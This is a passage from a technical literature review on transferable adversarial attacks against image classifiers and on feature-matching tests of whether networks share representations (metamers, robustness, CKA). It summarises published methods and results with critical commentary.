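TAP treats all layers alike, so it can't show which ones matter. In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues attacked one layer at a time in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their Activation Attack has the same objective as Sabour and colleagues' feature-matching attack, but uses ten gradient steps with momentum instead of the slow optimiser. For each source image, it picks a wrong class at random and uses a stored image from that class as its guide, choosing the one whose activations are farthest from the source's.

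For a chosen wrong label to transfer, the two networks must have more in common than a shared weakness. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that both have learned similar features, and that the direction from one class to another in representation space is also similar. They tested this with a budget of 0.07, or about 18 on the 0–255 scale. MI-FGSM, aimed at the target class, was the best of the output attacks they used for comparison. With ResNet-50 as the victim, the success rates were:

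| Surrogate and dataset | MI-FGSM: any wrong label | MI-FGSM: target label | Activation Attack: any wrong label | Activation Attack: target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.12% | 42.53% | 91.49% | 75.13% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 76.19% | 37.72% | 80.81% | 55.64% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.75% | 2.25% | 80.58% | 2.57% |

These results are for the best layer of each surrogate, and other layers gave much weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best layers were deep in DenseNet-121 but near the middle of VGG19. On ImageNet, DenseNet-121's early and middle layers transferred better than its deep ones. For a given surrogate, the curve of success against depth had the same shape for every victim. An attacker can therefore find the best layer by testing on any second network, without access to the victim. The shared shape also suggests that the best layer depends mainly on the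 surrogate, not on the depth at which the surrogate and victim stop being alike.

Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a property of the surrogate model that would predict the best layer to attack. The best layers tended to separate the classes well, meaning that representations of images from the same class pointed in similar directions, while those of images from different classes did not. But the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best one to attack, and they call their results inconclusive.

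On CIFAR-10, the chosen label transferred in three out of four cases, which is strong evidence that the networks arrange the ten classes in similar ways. On ImageNet, the attack caused many errors but rarely produced the guide's class, as Sabour and colleagues had also found. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that less accurate networks arrange their classes differently. Their later work points to another cause, the use of a single photograph to represent a whole class.

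### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang and colleagues start from an attack that already exists. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes an image x′ that an output attack has produced and uses it as a rough guide to a direction that may transfer. It then looks for a new image x″ that moves a chosen layer further in that direction. The two movements are:

Δ′ = φ(x′) − φ(x)  and  Δ″ = φ(x″) − φ(x)

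Larger perturbations generally transfer better, but x′ has usually used up most of its pixel budget, so an attacker can't just enlarge the pixel changes. The attack works at an inner layer because a different pattern of pixel changes within the same budget may still move that layer's activations much further.

ILA comes in two versions. The projection loss has no settings other than the choice of layer:

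maximise Δ″ · Δ′

The dot product increases when the new movement is longer, and when it points in a direction closer to the guide's. The flexible loss separates the two goals and weights them with a constant α:

maximise α · ‖Δ″‖/‖Δ′‖ + (Δ″ · Δ′)/(‖Δ″‖ ‖Δ′‖)

Suppose the output attack moves a layer with two activations by (2, 1). One candidate image moves it by (4, 2), twice as far in the same direction. A second moves it by (5, 1), 2.28 times as far but 15 degrees off. The projection loss scores them 10 and 11, so it ranks the second image higher because the extra length outweighs the change of direction. The flexible loss also ranks the second image higher when α is above about 0.13, and otherwise ranks the first higher.

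The projection loss gives ILA a usable gradient even at the original image, because the guide supplies a direction. Huang and colleagues therefore run the output attack for ten steps, return to the original image and run ILA for another ten. They compare the result with 20 steps of the output attack alone.

Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 4. With ResNet18 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the output attack, the networks' accuracies fell to:

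| Network | I-FGSM, 20 steps | I-FGSM then ILA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (the surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% |

ILA makes the attack slightly weaker on the surrogate and much stronger on the other three networks. The size of the gain depends on the attack that supplies the guide. Starting from MI-FGSM, which already transfers better than the plain iterated attack, ILA lowered DenseNet121's accuracy only from 35.1% to 30.4%. The plain iterated attack is a better guide for ILA, even though it transfers less well by itself. DeepFool, which stops just past the nearest class boundary, barely transfers by itself and left DenseNet121 with 89.1% accuracy. ILA lowered this to 43.8%, so even a very weak attack can point in a useful direction.

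The flexible loss lowered the three victims' accuracies by about another percentage point. Huang and colleagues had to tune α to get this drop, and the best value differed for each network, so an attacker who can't test on the victim would gain little from the flexible loss.

On ImageNet, they compared ILA with their own version of TAP, again using Inception-V3 as the surrogate. ILA reduced Inception-V4's accuracy to 16.3%, while TAP reduced it to 21.5%. Attacking one well-chosen layer therefore worked better than attacking all of them, although ILA had the advantage of choosing its layer.

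### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer matters a great deal. The 2018 version of the work by Huang and colleagues, which used the flexible loss, includes the full results for ResNet18. The accuracies after an attack on each layer were:

| Layer attacked in ResNet18 | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: first convolution | 12.3% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| 1: normalisation | 12.6% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
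| 2: first group of blocks | 15.4% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 3: second group | 12.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| 4: third group | 7.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| 5: fourth group | 5.5% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| 6: class scores | 6.0% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| I-FGSM alone | 3.3% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Attacking the third group of blocks works best on both victim models, but the advantage almost disappears one layer later. Attacking any layer, including the first convolution, works at least slightly better than attacking the output.

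To choose a layer without testing on a victim, Huang and colleagues run ILA once for each layer of the surrogate. In each run, they take the distance the representation moved at every layer and divide it by the distance it moved there under the output attack, ‖Δ″‖/‖Δ′‖. This ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack. Attacks on the last few layers show no clear peak, and the researchers choose the last layer that still has one. For ResNet18, this is the third group of blocks.

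Huang and colleagues tested the rule in 2019 on four surrogates, with I-FGSM as the starting attack. The rule found the best layer for ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121. For GoogLeNet it chose layer 9, but layer 3 was best for all three victims. The difference was small, since the victims' accuracies were only 0.6 to 1.3 points higher with layer 9 than with layer 3. Attacks on an early layer can therefore transfer as well as attacks on a much later one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single point up to which networks agree. The rule also requires some judgement, because Huang and colleagues do not define how high a peak must be. In 2018 they had picked layer 7 from DenseNet121's curves, rather than layer 6.

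### Three reasons a middle layer might win

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of middle layers to three factors, of which two favour later layers and one works against the last few.

The first is how well the guide matches the "best transfer direction", which they define as the perturbation that fools the most networks within the budget. They estimated it with a perturbation made to fool all four of their networks at once. At each layer of the surrogate, they measured the angle between the movements caused by this perturbation and by I-FGSM. The angle was smaller in later layers, so I-FGSM is a better guide there. Using the four-network perturbation as ILA's guide improved transfer, most of all for attacks on early layers. This fits the explanation, but the new guide was made using the victims' own weights, so some improvement was almost certain.

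The second factor is linearity. Maximising a dot product approximates the class boundary as flat and perpendicular to the guide. This approximation should be more accurate at a late layer, because fewer ReLUs lie between it and the output.

The third factor is too much linearity. At the surrogate's last layer, the class boundary is exactly flat. Huang and colleagues expect the "true decision boundary", the majority vote of many networks, to be curved there. An attack on the last layers would then fit the surrogate's boundary better than the true one, which matters for transfer.

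They tested the third factor by adding three linear layers to ResNet18, just before its last layer. One variant had an activation function after each new layer. The other had none, so its three new layers were equivalent to a single linear layer. As ILA attacked layers closer to the end of the network, its performance on other networks fell more slowly in the variant with activation functions. The extra nonlinearity also made attacks on earlier layers less effective, as expected from the second factor. Huang and colleagues conclude only that extreme linearity "is associated with" poor performance.

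A simpler explanation also fits this experiment. After ResNet18's fourth group of blocks, the network only averages the activations over positions and computes the class scores, and both steps are linear. Moving these activations in a fixed direction is therefore close to raising a fixed combination of class scores, so ILA at this layer is nearly an attack on the output. In the 2018 results, it also transfers about as well as I-FGSM, which does attack the output. DenseNet121's accuracy is 43.2% and 44.9% when ILA targets the last two layers, compared with 45.8% under I-FGSM. Adding ReLUs after these layers would make them less like outputs. This explanation doesn't require a curved majority boundary, which Huang and colleagues did not measure.

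The three factors don't fully explain the results for early layers, so something else must also affect which layers work. Both the match with the best transfer direction and the linearity should improve steadily with depth, so transfer should improve too, until the third factor outweighs them. In the 2018 results, transfer first gets worse, with DenseNet121's accuracy rising from 36.9% for attacks on the first convolution to 43.8% for attacks on the first group of blocks.

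In 2018, Huang and colleagues attacked each of the 256 channels in one layer of ResNet18 separately and tested the resulting images on GoogLeNet. Attacks transferred better when the channel's activations varied more across the dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that such channels carry information that many networks use. Another possibility is that these channels have a larger effect on ResNet18's later layers, so that disturbing them alters the image in more damaging ways.

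### Better directions within a layer

ILA's projection loss moves the surrogate's activations as far as possible along a chosen vector v in its representation space by maximising v · φ(x″). Later attacks kept this form of loss but used a v intended to work better.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, learn it from all the steps of the output attack, where ILA uses only the last. At each step t they record how far the layer has moved, Δₜ, and the loss at the output, lₜ. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the movement:

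minimise Σₜ (v · Δₜ − lₜ)² + λ‖v‖²

The fitted v is the direction in which the loss should rise fastest. If the output attack takes only one step, the method gives the same result as ILA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 8, I-FGSM fooled ten other ImageNet networks 25.25% of the time on average. ILA raised this to 56.45%, and the regression raised it to 60.42%.

The regression may contribute little. Li and colleagues ran these tests with λ set to infinity, which reduces v to a sum of the movements, each weighted by its loss. On CIFAR-100, this simplified version averaged a success rate of 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best finite λ. The improvement over ILA therefore comes mainly from combining several directions. Directions from early in the output attack also worked better than later ones. Both attacks transferred better with a guide from ten steps of I-FGSM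 than from 100, probably because the later steps fit the surrogate too closely.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, get the direction from the gradient of the true class's score with respect to each activation, which shows how much that activation supports the class. This gradient is noisy on a single image, so their attack, FIA, averages it over many copies of the image with random pixels blanked out. Averaging tends to cancel support that depends on a few pixels and preserve support that comes from the object. The attack then uses the averages as weights, lowering activations with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* also covers an earlier, coarser method that gives each channel a single weight.

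Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack has the same aim as FIA, but compares each activation with an average instead of using gradients of the class score. The difference matters for transfer. Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues fooled ResNet-152 on 64.9% of images with FIA and on 25.5% with the Feature Disruptive Attack. Naseer and colleagues' method, which only maximises distance at one layer, reached 31.8%, and MI-FGSM, an ordinary output attack, reached 29.7%. Moving a representation as far as possible therefore transferred little or no better than attacking the output.

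FIA's success is weaker evidence for the special role of middle layers than it seems. Its weights are gradients of the class score, so its objective is a linear approximation of that score, averaged over many altered copies of the image. Some of the benefit may come from the averaging, which an attacker can also use with a loss on the model's output.

### Modelling whole classes

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) replace the single guide image with a model of the whole target class. For each class, they train a small network that uses the activations at a chosen layer to estimate the probability that they came from an image of that class. The attack changes the pixels to raise this probability for the target class. Papers abbreviate both this method, the Feature Distribution Attack, and the unrelated Feature Disruptive Attack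 as FDA.

The best version also rewards movement away from the original representation. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, it made ResNet-50 assign the target class, one of 1,000, to 30.9% of images, compared with 2.2% for MI-FGSM. The earlier Activation Attack had reached 2.57% with the same two architectures and a slightly larger budget. The two networks must therefore arrange the ImageNet classes more similarly than the 2019 paper concluded, and the use of a single guide image explains much of the earlier attack's low success rate.

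Inkawhich and colleagues also used the class networks to measure how much an attack raised the estimated probability of the target class at each layer of the victims. MI-FGSM had its largest effect on the last layers of the surrogate and much less effect on the victims. Attacks on the best layer raised the probability throughout the surrogate and the victims. This is more direct evidence of shared features than a changed label, because it shows that activations in the victims' inner layers also came to resemble those of the target class.

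Inkawhich and colleagues found a possible sign of where features become specific to one network. The class networks' predictions agreed little with the surrogate's final output up to the best layer, but agreement rose sharply just after it. They interpret this as the point where the surrogate stops building features that suit the task and starts adapting them to its own output. However, they measured only the surrogate, so the result shows that its later layers resemble its output more, but doesn't show that other networks lack those layers' features.

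A follow-up makes it harder to dismiss the late layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, extended the attack to several layers at once and added the ordinary output loss. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the target label transferred at these rates:

| Attack | Target label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.0% | 44.7% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 90.3% |
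| One layer and the output loss | 40.3% | 84.4% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 94.2% |
| Five layers and the output loss | 57.9% | 90.9% |

An attack that uses only the output loss transfers very badly, but adding that loss to an attack on one layer doubles the targeted success rate. Without it, the change in the middle layer often did not carry through the surrogate's last few layers, and even the surrogate did not reliably give the image the target label. Adding the output loss also lowers the rate at which images get any wrong label, so it helps only when the attacker wants a specific one.

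Inkawhich and colleagues also trained networks on two sets of 15 broad classes with no photographs in common. Ten of the classes had the same name in both sets but covered different species or objects. For example, the "bird" class contained jays and magpies in one set and robins and chickadees in the other. The five-layer attack with the output loss still made a DenseNet-121 trained on one set classify 63.1% of images made on a ResNet-50 trained on the other as the target class, compared with 11.7% for MI-FGSM. The shared features therefore don't depend on training both networks on the same photographs.

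Adding the output loss made the attack less successful when the surrogate's classes differed more from the victim's. With a surrogate trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a victim trained on 15 broad ones, it lowered the five-layer attack's success rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. This is the clearest support for the original idea, because the middle layers' features still helped the attacker even though the class boundaries no longer did.

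### The ranking in 2026

Each of these papers reports that its own method beats earlier ones, but they use different surrogates, budgets and numbers of steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under a common set-up. They mostly used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and ten steps. The victims included convolutional networks and four transformers. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks that use a feature loss and some that use an output loss:

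| Attack | Loss | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | output | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | output | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| ILA | feature | 68.7% | 33.4% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| FIA | feature | 71.2% | 40.2% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| RPA | feature | 85.8% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 35.9% |
| P2FA | feature | 97.9% | 84.0% | 83.2% | 43.7% |
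| BFA | feature | 94.1% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 52.7% |
| MEF | output | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | output | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

ILA and FIA now do little better than MI-FGSM, and on ViT they do slightly worse. Newer feature attacks are far stronger. RPA keeps FIA's approach but masks whole patches of various sizes when it averages the gradients. BFA also changes how FIA computes its weights, using images produced during an attack to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that transfer. P2FA first perturbs the activations directly, then searches for pixels that produce the changed activations.

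The best output attacks are stronger still. MEF searches for images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, so that a small difference between networks is less likely to undo the attack. OPS averages over many random transformations and perturbations. Neither targets a middle layer, yet OPS fools ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 52.7% for BFA. An attack can therefore transfer without explicitly targeting shared features.

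The 2026 comparison probably underrates ILA. Li and colleagues also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and their ILA attack fooled Inception-v3 on 61.2% of images with a budget of about 13. In the 2026 comparison, ILA reached 33.4% with a larger budget. Li and colleagues ran ILA for 100 steps and chose the layer by Huang and colleagues' rule, so the comparison's limit of ten steps, and perhaps its choice of layer, may have lowered ILA's success rate. The comparison also uses one ordinary surrogate for most attacks, and a slightly robust surrogate might change the ranking.

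Feature attacks are much weaker against ViT than against convolutional networks. FIA falls from 71.2% on VGG-16 to 12.6% on ViT, and BFA from 94.1% to 52.7%. MI-FGSM, which does not target the middle layers, also falls from 57.9% to 14.5%, so these drops are not evidence that a transformer's middle layers in particular have less in common with ResNet-50's.

Feature losses can also train a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial one. Wang and colleagues include one, LTP, which is trained to maximise the distance between clean and altered activations. It fooled Swin on 94.1% of images and ViT on 53.5%, far more than ILA or FIA, even though it doesn't weight activations by importance. Training on many images may push the generator towards changes that work in general, a pressure that is absent when attacking a single image.

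## 2019–2023: Testing whether networks share features with each other and with people

An attack that transfers is only indirect evidence that two networks share features. Feature matching tests this more directly. A researcher alters one image until its representation in one network matches that of another image, then gives both images to a second network and measures how close their representations are there. If the second network relies on the same features, the images should match there too. People can take a version of the test by saying what the altered image shows.

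### Matching images in adversarially trained networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Their adversarial training chooses the weights that solve:

minimise the average over training images of [ max J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

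The limit ε here applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not to the change in any one pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues then picked random pairs of photographs and altered each source to match its guide at the layer before the readout. They used the same objective as Sabour and colleagues but set no limit on how much the pixels could change. In the ordinary network, the altered image usually still looked like its source. In the adversarially trained network, it took on the main visible features of the guide. The procedure also worked in that network when the search started from random noise, and when the guide came from a class absent from the training data.

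This comparison doesn't show whether the ordinary network needed only a small change or the search happened to stop early, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated it with limits on the perturbation's length. In the ordinary network, the image's representation came close to the guide's while the image itself stayed close to its source. In the adversarially trained network, the match remained poor until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. They suggest that in such a network, two images may have to look alike before their representations can match.

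Adversarial training only requires the network to be stable within a distance ε of each training image, so the effect extends well beyond that requirement. However, the evidence is a failed gradient search, which might have missed a close match that people can't see.

*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) supports the main result with a different method. It trains a simple generator to turn an encoder's representations back into images, and the reconstructions are better when the encoder was adversarially trained.

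### Model metamers

Engstrom and colleagues showed the resemblance with example images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues measured it with human observers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at one layer of a network.

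To make one, Feather and colleagues start from random noise and take 24,000 gradient steps to minimise:

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Feather and colleagues used no source photograph or pixel budget, so their images, unlike feature adversaries, were not pushed to look like a different object. They also left out any image prior, because they wanted to see what the network's own activations specify.

Two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. (In networks with connections that skip layers, Feather and colleagues only used layers where all the branches meet.) Layers before the matched one can respond quite differently to the two images.

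The search never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues required each metamer to pass two checks. Its activations had to match the photograph's better than chance on three measures of similarity, and the network had to put both images in the same category. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training images.

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. A participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or one of its metamers. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For unaltered photographs, participants in an earlier laboratory version were right 89% of the time, and online participants did at least as well.

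Feather and colleagues tested five standard networks on 22 people and five networks trained on larger datasets on 21. The results depended on the layer in the same way each time:

- Metamers from early layers closely resembled the photograph, and in most networks people recognised them fully.
- Recognition fell as the matched layer got deeper.
- At the last layers, recognition was close to chance. Many of these metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern.

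The networks themselves recognised the metamers from every layer about as well as they recognised the photographs. A network that classifies ordinary photographs well can therefore represent a photograph of a bear and a patch of noise almost identically in its late layers.

Feather and colleagues found the same decline in four networks that had learned from images without labels, so training on class labels is not the cause. The decline also appeared in networks that rely more on shape because they were trained on images with altered textures, and in two networks that recognise spoken words.

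### What makes metamers recognisable

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers much easier for people to recognise, in both ResNet50 and AlexNet. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so noise in the training images doesn't explain the improvement. People still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs in every network that Feather and colleagues tested.

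Adding a smoothness prior when searching for metamers in an ordinary AlexNet also helped, but less than adversarial training did. The noisy appearance of ordinary metamers is therefore only part of the problem.

A network that resists attacks better does not necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between resistance to output attacks and recognition of last-layer metamers was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

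Two modified versions of AlexNet separate the properties more clearly. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. They resisted output attacks equally well, and both resisted feature adversaries better than the ordinary AlexNet. Yet people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's. A feature-matching attack that allows only small changes to the image tests whether a photograph's representation can be moved without visibly changing the photograph, whereas metamers test what other images can share that representation, however different they look.

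Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. They found that 28 other networks mostly misclassified late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50, but recognised those from adversarially trained versions more often. Across 219 layers of various networks, people largely recognised the same metamers as other networks did.

Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has many "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning that it responds the same way to images that other networks and people distinguish. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances rather than only replace them with new ones, because other networks are better at recognising a network's metamers after that network has been adversarially trained.

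People might have invariances that no one else shares. Testing this directly would require the gradients of a person's visual system, which no one can compute. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are not inevitable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. *MAME*, a later metamer method, uses people's judgements to guide the search.

The metamer test can show that a network's vision differs from human vision, but it cannot show that the two are closely alike. A network that copied its input to its output would pass, because its metamers would look exactly like the photographs. The test also uses images far from anything the networks were trained on, so a network that fails may still behave like people on ordinary photographs, where networks and people often agree.

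### Matching in one network and measuring in another

Two years before the metamer study, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested whether matches hold in other networks under an ordinary pixel budget. The surrogates were ten ResNet50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Their robustness parameter, ε, is the limit on the length of the perturbations used in training, and it ranged from 0 to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image of 150,528 numbers, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each number by less than a tenth of a brightness level, and one of length 5 by about three levels. The networks the paper calls "slightly robust" have therefore learned to withstand only very small changes.

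For each surrogate, Springer and colleagues:

1. chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 1,000 different classes, with 10 as guides and 990 as sources;
2. altered every source to match every guide at the layer before the readout, with a budget of 16 out of 255, which gave 9,900 images;
3. gave each altered image and its guide to a victim network;
4. calculated the cosine of the angle between the victim's two representations, and averaged it over all 9,900 pairs.

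The attack used gradient steps with momentum and randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image at every step, which usually improves transfer. The 12 victims had no adversarial training. Eight were convolutional networks and four used transformers. One of the transformers was CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The table shows the average cosines for five victims:

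| Victim | Surrogate 0 | Surrogate 0.1 | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Raising the parameter from 0 to 0.1 increased the cosine for all 12 victims. The cosine was highest with surrogates at 0.1 to 0.5 for the convolutional victims and at 0.25 to 1 for the transformers.

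Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features. They suspect that when a wrong label transfers between two ordinary networks, the attack has changed a few very fragile features that both use. A slightly robust network shares many features with every victim network they tested. They suggest that as the parameter rises further, the network ignores more of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so the overlap shrinks again.

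Attacks on the surrogate's output showed a similar pattern. These attacks raise the score of a chosen wrong class, and the victims gave the image that class at the following rates:

| Victim | Surrogate 0 | Surrogate 0.1 | Surrogate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Inkawhich and colleagues' Feature Distribution Attack, which targets an inner layer, had reached 43.5% on VGG16 with an ordinary surrogate. Giving the surrogate a little adversarial training therefore helped an output attack more than switching to an inner layer had.

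### The missing baseline

CLIP's cosine similarities are hard to interpret because its representations of unrelated photographs may point in similar directions even without an attack. With the ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity is already 0.529, but the output attack from the same surrogate produces the chosen label only 0.4% of the time.

Suppose two unrelated images have the representations (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.92 because both strongly activate the first unit, even though their other activations do not overlap. If a victim network has a large component like this that all images share, every pair of images will have a high cosine similarity, whether or not an attacker has matched their representations.

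Springer and colleagues do not give the average cosine between the guides and the unaltered sources, which would serve as a baseline. If matching never moves the victim's representation away from the guide on average, the baseline can be no higher than the lowest cosine in that victim's row. The difference between the lowest and highest cosines is 0.084 for CLIP (0.529 to 0.613), 0.195 for VGG16, and 0.140 for ViT, whose cosine never exceeds 0.206. These cosines show only that transfer to CLIP improves a little, although Springer and colleagues describe it as high.

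The missing baseline matters less for one of their two conclusions, that slightly robust surrogates share more features, because this only requires comparisons within a row, where the baseline is the same. The label attacks and two-dimensional maps of the victims' representations also support this conclusion. On these maps, images with the same guide clustered together when the surrogate was slightly robust, and a component shared by all images would not produce separate clusters.

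The claim that ordinary networks share few features depends on the absolute cosine similarities. ViT's 0.066 supports it well, because it means the representations of the altered image and its guide are almost perpendicular. VGG16's 0.333 supports it less clearly, and DenseNet121's 0.672 could reflect either substantial transfer or a high baseline similarity.

The CIFAR-10 results are also less favourable to it. In VGG16, an ordinary surrogate gave a cosine of 0.736, and the best slightly robust one raised it only to 0.749. In CLIP, the cosine stayed between 0.755 and 0.773 for all the surrogates.

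The fall at high robustness may also be due to the limit on perturbation size. Engstrom and colleagues found that matching two images inside an adversarially trained network takes a large change to the pixels. A budget of 16 allows a perturbation of length 24 at most, which may not be enough for a surrogate with a parameter of 5. Springer and colleagues do not report how closely the images matched inside the surrogate. If the match was poor, there was less to transfer, and VGG16's return to 0.333 would be weak evidence about which features the two networks share.

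### Centered kernel alignment

Most researchers compare networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA) rather than cosines between single pairs of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA first subtracts the average representation, which removes a component that all the images share, and then compares how two networks arrange the whole set of images.

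To calculate it, a researcher gives the same N images to both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. This produces two matrices, R and R′, with one row per image and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the score is:

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant factor, the entries of R′ᵀR are the covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The layers can therefore have different numbers of units, and their units do not have to be matched beforehand.

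*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes an equivalent calculation. It uses an N by N table for each network, containing the dot products between the images' centred representations. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are the same up to a scale factor, and 0 when they are orthogonal.

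Some changes to a representation leave the score the same:

- Adding a constant to a unit's activations has no effect, because centring removes it.
- Multiplying all activations by the same number has no effect, because the denominator grows as much as the numerator.
- Rotating or reflecting the representation, or reordering its units, has no effect. Such a change multiplies R by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, so the table of dot products becomes (RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) sets out.

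Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map would be useless for layers with more units than there are images. In such a layer, a linear map can usually turn any arrangement of the images into any other, so all networks would look equally similar.

But CKA can be low for networks that compute the same features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs two representations that differ only by an invertible linear map and have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. Two networks get the same score if they compute the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance, but one multiplies the first feature by √M and the other multiplies the second by √M. With M = 100, each network scales up a different feature by a factor of ten, and CKA is 0.02. In a ReLU network,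 the next layer's weights can cancel this rescaling, so the two networks could give identical outputs.

CKA also sometimes disagrees with other measures. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Similarity between robust architectures

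CKA can also err by giving a high score to networks that use different features. Haydn Jones illustrates this in *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about work with three colleagues. One network might have a unit that detects cats' ears, and another a unit that detects cats' tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the units' activations are correlated. If ten of 20 photographs show a cat's ears, nine of those also show its tail, and the other ten show neither, the CKA of the two units is 0.82.

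Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used feature matching to separate features that usually occur together, such as a cat's ears and tail. They paired photographs from different classes, such as a toucan and a cat, and altered the toucan image until its activations in one network matched the cat's. If that network recognises cats only by their tails, the ideal result is a toucan with a cat's tail. A second network that relies on ears should not respond to this image as a cat. They made many such images with the first network, gave them to both networks and measured how similar the two networks' activations were using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

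Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA between pairs was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on the matched images. It rose as the networks became more robust, even between different architectures. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

Matching in a robust network visibly changes the image, as in the example of the toucan with a tail. In an ordinary network, the altered image usually still looks like a toucan, and the match depends on changes that people barely notice. A low CKA on such images therefore largely repeats Sabour and colleagues' finding that a match made in one network often fails in others. The matching test alone cannot show whether each network also uses these faint patterns to classify photographs. If so, ordinary networks do rely on different features. If the patterns instead work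 only because they hardly ever occur in photographs, the low score is weaker evidence about the features networks normally use.

Robust networks may also score highly because an image matched inside one of them visibly resembles its guide, so any competent network should respond to the two images in much the same way. Feather and colleagues found a link between human and network recognition of metamers, which supports this explanation. It would also help explain why Jones and colleagues found that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric. Ordinary networks can respond to the visible features in a robust network's matched images, but robust networks are insensitive to much of the faint noise in an ordinary network's images.

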